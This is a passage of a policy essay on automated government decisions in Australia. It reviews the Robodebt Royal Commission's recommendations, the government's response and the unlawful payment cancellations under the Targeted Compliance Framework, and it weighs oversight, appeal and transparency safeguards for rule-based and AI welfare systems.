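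The manual version and the 2017 change do not refute this reply, because neither restored the old duty to obtain pay records. Staff who can only approve an average do not provide human oversight. The step that mattered was finding out what the person had earned, and both staff and software could skip it.

Culture better explains why officials adopted averaging against legal advice and defended it for so long. If the culture had been more honest, the government would probably have stopped by early 2017, when the Commission considered the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality apparent. The loss of the evidence check, which automation encouraged, better explains the large number of false debts. There would probably have been far fewer if the same ministers and managers had kept the old checks.

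Henman's argument still matters for reform, because rules on automation cannot make a government want to obey them. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, similarly argues that recent reforms protect people better but do little about the structural causes. Holmes wrote that whether the public service could prevent another Robodebt would depend on what the government in power wanted, because "culture is set from the top down".

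### The government's response

The government agreed with Holmes on that point when it replied in November 2023. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some of them only "in principle". Accepting a recommendation "in principle" meant that the government supported its aim but preferred another way of achieving it or wanted to consider the matter further.

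One of those was the recommendation to attach legal advice to budget proposals. The government preferred clear and concise summaries, which it thought ministers would find more useful than full copies. Summaries are reasonable for busy readers, but a department could still get a proposal through Cabinet the way Robodebt got through, by rewriting it until the legal problem no longer appeared in it. The government did accept that a proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with the advice, which would make such rewriting harder.

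The government accepted both of the Commission's recommendations on automation in full, but the Commission had only asked it to consider acting. On recommendation 17.1, the government said it had committed to developing a consistent legal framework, but elsewhere in the same response said it would "consider opportunities" for one. It promised to consider transparency that would enable independent scrutiny, but did not specifically promise to release business rules and algorithms. On recommendation 17.2, it promised appropriate oversight and said it would consider creating or expanding an audit body. It also pointed to planned privacy reforms that would let people request meaningful information about how agencies make certain automated decisions.

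The Commission's website counts 57 recommendations because it includes an unnumbered one from the end of the report. In it, Holmes proposed repealing section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. The exemption covers papers like the 2015 proposal that left out averaging. Under Holmes's change, the government could keep Cabinet documents confidential only where it could identify a public interest reason. The government classed her recommendation as a "closing observation" and rejected it, arguing that ministers need confidentiality to speak frankly in Cabinet.

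## Whether the recommended safeguards would prevent another Robodebt

Both sets of recommendations rely on three safeguards: officials who check automated decisions, ways for people to challenge those decisions, and openness about how the systems work. Robodebt is a poor test of these safeguards because the department had removed or weakened all three. A later Australian system is a better test because it kept officials and rights of review but still operated unlawfully for more than two years.

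### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), introduced in 2018, is the partly automated system that suspends, reduces or cancels unemployment payments when people do not meet their job-search duties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, Services Australia makes the payments, and private employment services providers set most people's duties. People who miss a duty without a valid reason collect demerit points, and those who collect enough can enter a "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs them one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third leads to cancellation, after which they must wait four weeks and apply again.

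Until April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if they found that someone had failed persistently and without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the relevant section. Officials now also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

In practice, the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces this to a misunderstanding within DEWR, where the policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The error began with inattention, whereas Robodebt's managers had legal warnings from the start.

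By the time DEWR's secretary paused these cancellations in July 2024, 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46 per cent of them were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of those using the employment service. The Ombudsman also found DEWR's approach to compensation unfair. People who wanted to claim further losses had to find old records, as people had under Robodebt, even though the agencies had made the mistake.

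Suspensions affect far more people. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites figures from Deloitte, which reviewed the TCF's computer system. In one quarter, 194,670 people, about 30 per cent of those with job-search duties, had a payment suspended. Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

### Human oversight

Officials find mistakes when their job is to look into a person's circumstances. Before someone enters the penalty zone, Services Australia assesses whether they can meet their duties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agency's assessors judged many people unable to do so and sent them back to the start of the process. These officials were correcting mistakes made by private providers rather than by a computer, but the same kind of enquiry would have exposed many false Robodebt debts.

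The usual objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Researchers have documented it in fields such as aviation and medicine, but it is less clear how strongly it affects welfare officials.

The TCF had a more basic problem, which was that its process had no step at which officers could decide whether a penalty was appropriate. Being sceptical of the computer would therefore have made no difference in those 964 cases. Officers also often knew too little about people's circumstances, because providers did not pass on enough information. Carney cites similar findings by Victoria Adelmant and Jennifer Raso on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Frontline officials there had to answer questions about outcomes they knew little about and relied on others to correct them.

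In Robodebt's manual version, a debt that an officer based only on averaged tax data was as unlawful as one the software had calculated, because none of Murphy's four conditions for an invalid debt depends on who did the averaging.

To review decisions rather than just approve them, officials need evidence from outside the system and enough time to read it. They have to apply the legal test themselves, at a step the software cannot skip, and the payment should continue until they have done so. The agency should also record how often officials disagree with the system, because if they almost never do, they may not be checking its decisions.

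The government has promised some of this. It announced $44 million for the TCF in its December 2025 mid-year budget update, largely for "human decision-makers", according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Carney understood DEWR to have committed to always involving public servants in decisions on sanctions. But in August 2026 DEWR's secretary described a narrower commitment, promising "human involvement in key parts of the decision-making process" and the proper use of discretion "where required by law" (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

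On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two of the paused penalties. It can again cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect with their provider within four weeks, and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. DEWR expects the other paused penalties, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful, to return in early 2027. Duggan was discussing this second group when he promised human involvement. For the October penalties he promised software changes, testing and better guidance for decision-makers, so it is unclear whether an official decides each cancellation. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, claims in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that payments can again be cancelled "without human oversight".

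Five organisations on DEWR's reference group for the TCF opposed the move. In The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), they said DEWR had not answered their questions about whether the system was lawful, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its helpline. They also said more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled under these rules in one year before the pause. At an hour each, reviewing that many cases would take about 50 full-time officials, so the number of cases alone does not rule out having a person decide each one.

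One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The system started the four-week countdown on the day a person missed an appointment or other duty, but the law required it to start when the person was first notified. Carney uses a similar figure for people "placed in jeopardy of cancellation", which is safer wording because some people may have reconnected in time or lost their payment anyway.

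### Contestability

Tribunal members were among the first in government to get the law on Robodebt right. Carney, who was one of them, counts about 210 first-level decisions against its debts. The court case that ended averaging took until 2019, but courts can act much faster. In 1977 the High Court took months to decide a dispute over the refusal of unemployment payments during the summer break.

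Carney argues that appeals like these cannot keep up with automated errors. He calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, or about 400 of the 794,000. People first had to go through two internal reviews, although the law required only one. The department also avoided making the formal "decision" that a person needed to appeal. Because the department neither applied its tribunal losses to other people nor appealed them, the question never reached the tribunal's second level, where the hearing and the reasons would have been public.

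The new Administrative Review Tribunal took over in October 2024 with powers meant to close these gaps. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, which can inquire into them. After a referral, the agency has three months to tell the council what it has done. The tribunal can also publish anonymised first-level decisions and send important cases to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account.

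If these powers had existed in 2017, ministers would have found it harder to say they had not heard about the rulings on averaging. But results so far are mixed. The tribunal made its first referral in December 2024, over an error in how Centrelink assigned earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. Carney estimates that there were at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The department had suspended recovery of the affected debts soon after the tribunal's ruling, a much better response than in Robodebt, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal neither detected nor referred the unlawful cancellations in the TCF.

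Three months is also a long time for an automated system. At Robodebt's average of roughly 340,000 reviews a year, the department would have started another 85,000 before it had to report. Even then, the law does not guarantee that an agency will fix the problem. In Britain, the government lost a similar argument over how Universal Credit treated irregular earnings but refused to change the general scheme because rebuilding it would cost too much.

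Carney would therefore add a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He wants it to judge welfare systems by the harm they can do rather than sort them into levels of risk. As the earnings error shows, a mistake of a few dollars a fortnight can look minor until it has gone on for years and affected thousands of people.

Carney also doubts that consulting people in advance, which both Rinta-Kahila's team and the Commission recommended, would work for a scheme like Robodebt. A government that expects to save billions will not publicise its plan before the Budget. He suggests launching such schemes as trials that the government must be prepared to change, even if this reduces the savings.

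A new regulator might also fail to use its powers, as the Commission found the Ombudsman did during Robodebt despite having strong ones. A 2025 law has since widened the Ombudsman's access to records and required agency heads and their staff to assist the office, and its two TCF reports were much blunter than its 2017 report on Robodebt. But the Ombudsman can only recommend changes. In August 2025 the office told DEWR to establish the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers that Parliament had required in 2022. DEWR agreed, but in late October 2026 it was still considering feedback on a draft, and the two penalties had already resumed. A regulator that could order an agency to keep a system switched off until its safeguards were ready would have prevented the penalties from resuming first.

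### Transparency

Even the lawyers who challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court did not know in detail how it worked. Carney argues that welfare agencies should disclose on their websites every use of automation and give people access to the code on request, including code bought from private companies. If no company will sell software on those terms, he says, the government should build its own.

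In its 2024 consultation on automated decisions, the Attorney-General's Department instead asked how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about government processes and systems. Carney thinks this is the wrong question for welfare, though he accepts that there may be a case for more flexibility in areas such as commerce and customs.

The government's concern is reasonable for some systems. If Centrelink published the size of discrepancy that triggers a fraud investigation, people could keep their false claims just below it. But the concern does not apply to a rule for calculating someone's debt. Knowing that Robodebt divided annual income by 26 would not have helped anyone cheat, and it would have helped many people prove that the result was wrong. Agencies should therefore publish the rules they use to decide what people owe or receive. They could instead give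 their rules for choosing whom to investigate to an independent auditor, although Carney would probably find this too cautious.

Disclosing how a system works doesn't guarantee that its faults will be corrected. Carney writes that by March 2018 every interested Australian knew that a crude form of automation was behind the debts, but the government kept using averaging for another 20 months. In the TCF, the new discretion was created by the word "may" in an Act that was public the whole time. Publishing the system's rules might have allowed an outsider to notice that none of them dealt with this discretion, but somebody would still have had to compare the rules with the Act.

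Current practice falls well short of Carney's proposal. Services Australia's transparency statement lists only the types of work for which it may use automation, and agencies have not consistently followed a general requirement to publish statements about their use of AI.

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such decisions. People may learn from these policies that a program was involved, but not how it reached the result.

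New provisions for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, are meant to inform people in the decision notice itself that a computer program made the decision. This is more useful than a general privacy policy because people receive the notice when they have something to dispute.

### Progress on the Commission's two recommendations

The government has been slow to act on the consistent legal framework that the Commission proposed in Recommendation 17.1. During the 2024 consultation, officials spoke to 46 organisations and received more than 40 submissions. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting how anyone would monitor or enforce the new rules. He says the government did not return to the subject until July 2026, when ministers committed to developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, with the Attorney-General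 leading the work. Carney thinks the announcement had too little detail to justify much optimism. The independent MP Kate Chaney put forward a private member's bill in September 2026, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

The wait has itself caused harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that DEWR was drafting the Digital Protections Framework in 2022 and 2023 but postponed it after the Royal Commission to keep it consistent with the Attorney-General's work. A recommendation meant to protect people from automation therefore delayed protections that Parliament had already required. The Ombudsman said DEWR could have introduced the framework and revised it later.

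Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but Carney considers its enforcement powers unclear. Since December 2025, a government-wide policy has required agencies to make someone accountable for each use of AI and to assess its risks. These internal controls are useful, but Robodebt and the TCF both went wrong inside agencies that already had internal controls.

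### From fixed rules to AI

Robodebt's rule was simple enough for anyone to check with a calculator. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which sorts unemployed Australians into different levels of employment support, is already harder to check. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates a probability from a weighted combination of a person's characteristics. If the government published the weights, an expert could recalculate someone's score. To judge whether the score was a good prediction, the expert would also need data on how often the instrument misclassifies people, and Carney reports that no such data is available. The government announced in May 2026 that it would replace the instrument.

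A large AI model would be even harder to understand, because it may contain billions of learned numbers, none of which is a readable rule like "divide by 26". Publishing those numbers would let experts test the model but would not tell a recipient why their payment had stopped. A language model can produce an explanation in plain English, but that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

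Several lessons from Robodebt apply unchanged to AI. An agency still needs legal authority for each decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretion, because the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise it. The agency must also prove that a debt exists. A model's prediction that someone was probably overpaid is no better proof of what they earned in a particular fortnight than Robodebt's average was.

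Agencies also need to be able to stop a system quickly and completely, and to confirm that it has stopped. After DEWR paused cancellations, the TCF automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments.

Testing matters just as much for AI, but requires a different method. One worked example was enough to show that averaging could create a false debt. A learned model will always make some mistakes, so the agency has to measure how many it makes, how serious they are and whether they fall more heavily on some groups, such as casual workers or First Nations people. It must also repeat the tests whenever the model or the population changes. Carney favours a proposal by Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for an oversight body that would do this continually and also review individual cases.

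Appeals need new methods too. José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, whose work Carney cites, argues that people should be able to show how their case differs from similar ones and raise facts the system did not consider. They should also be able to challenge the whole system by questioning how the government approved and monitored it. They would need the test results more than the code to do this.
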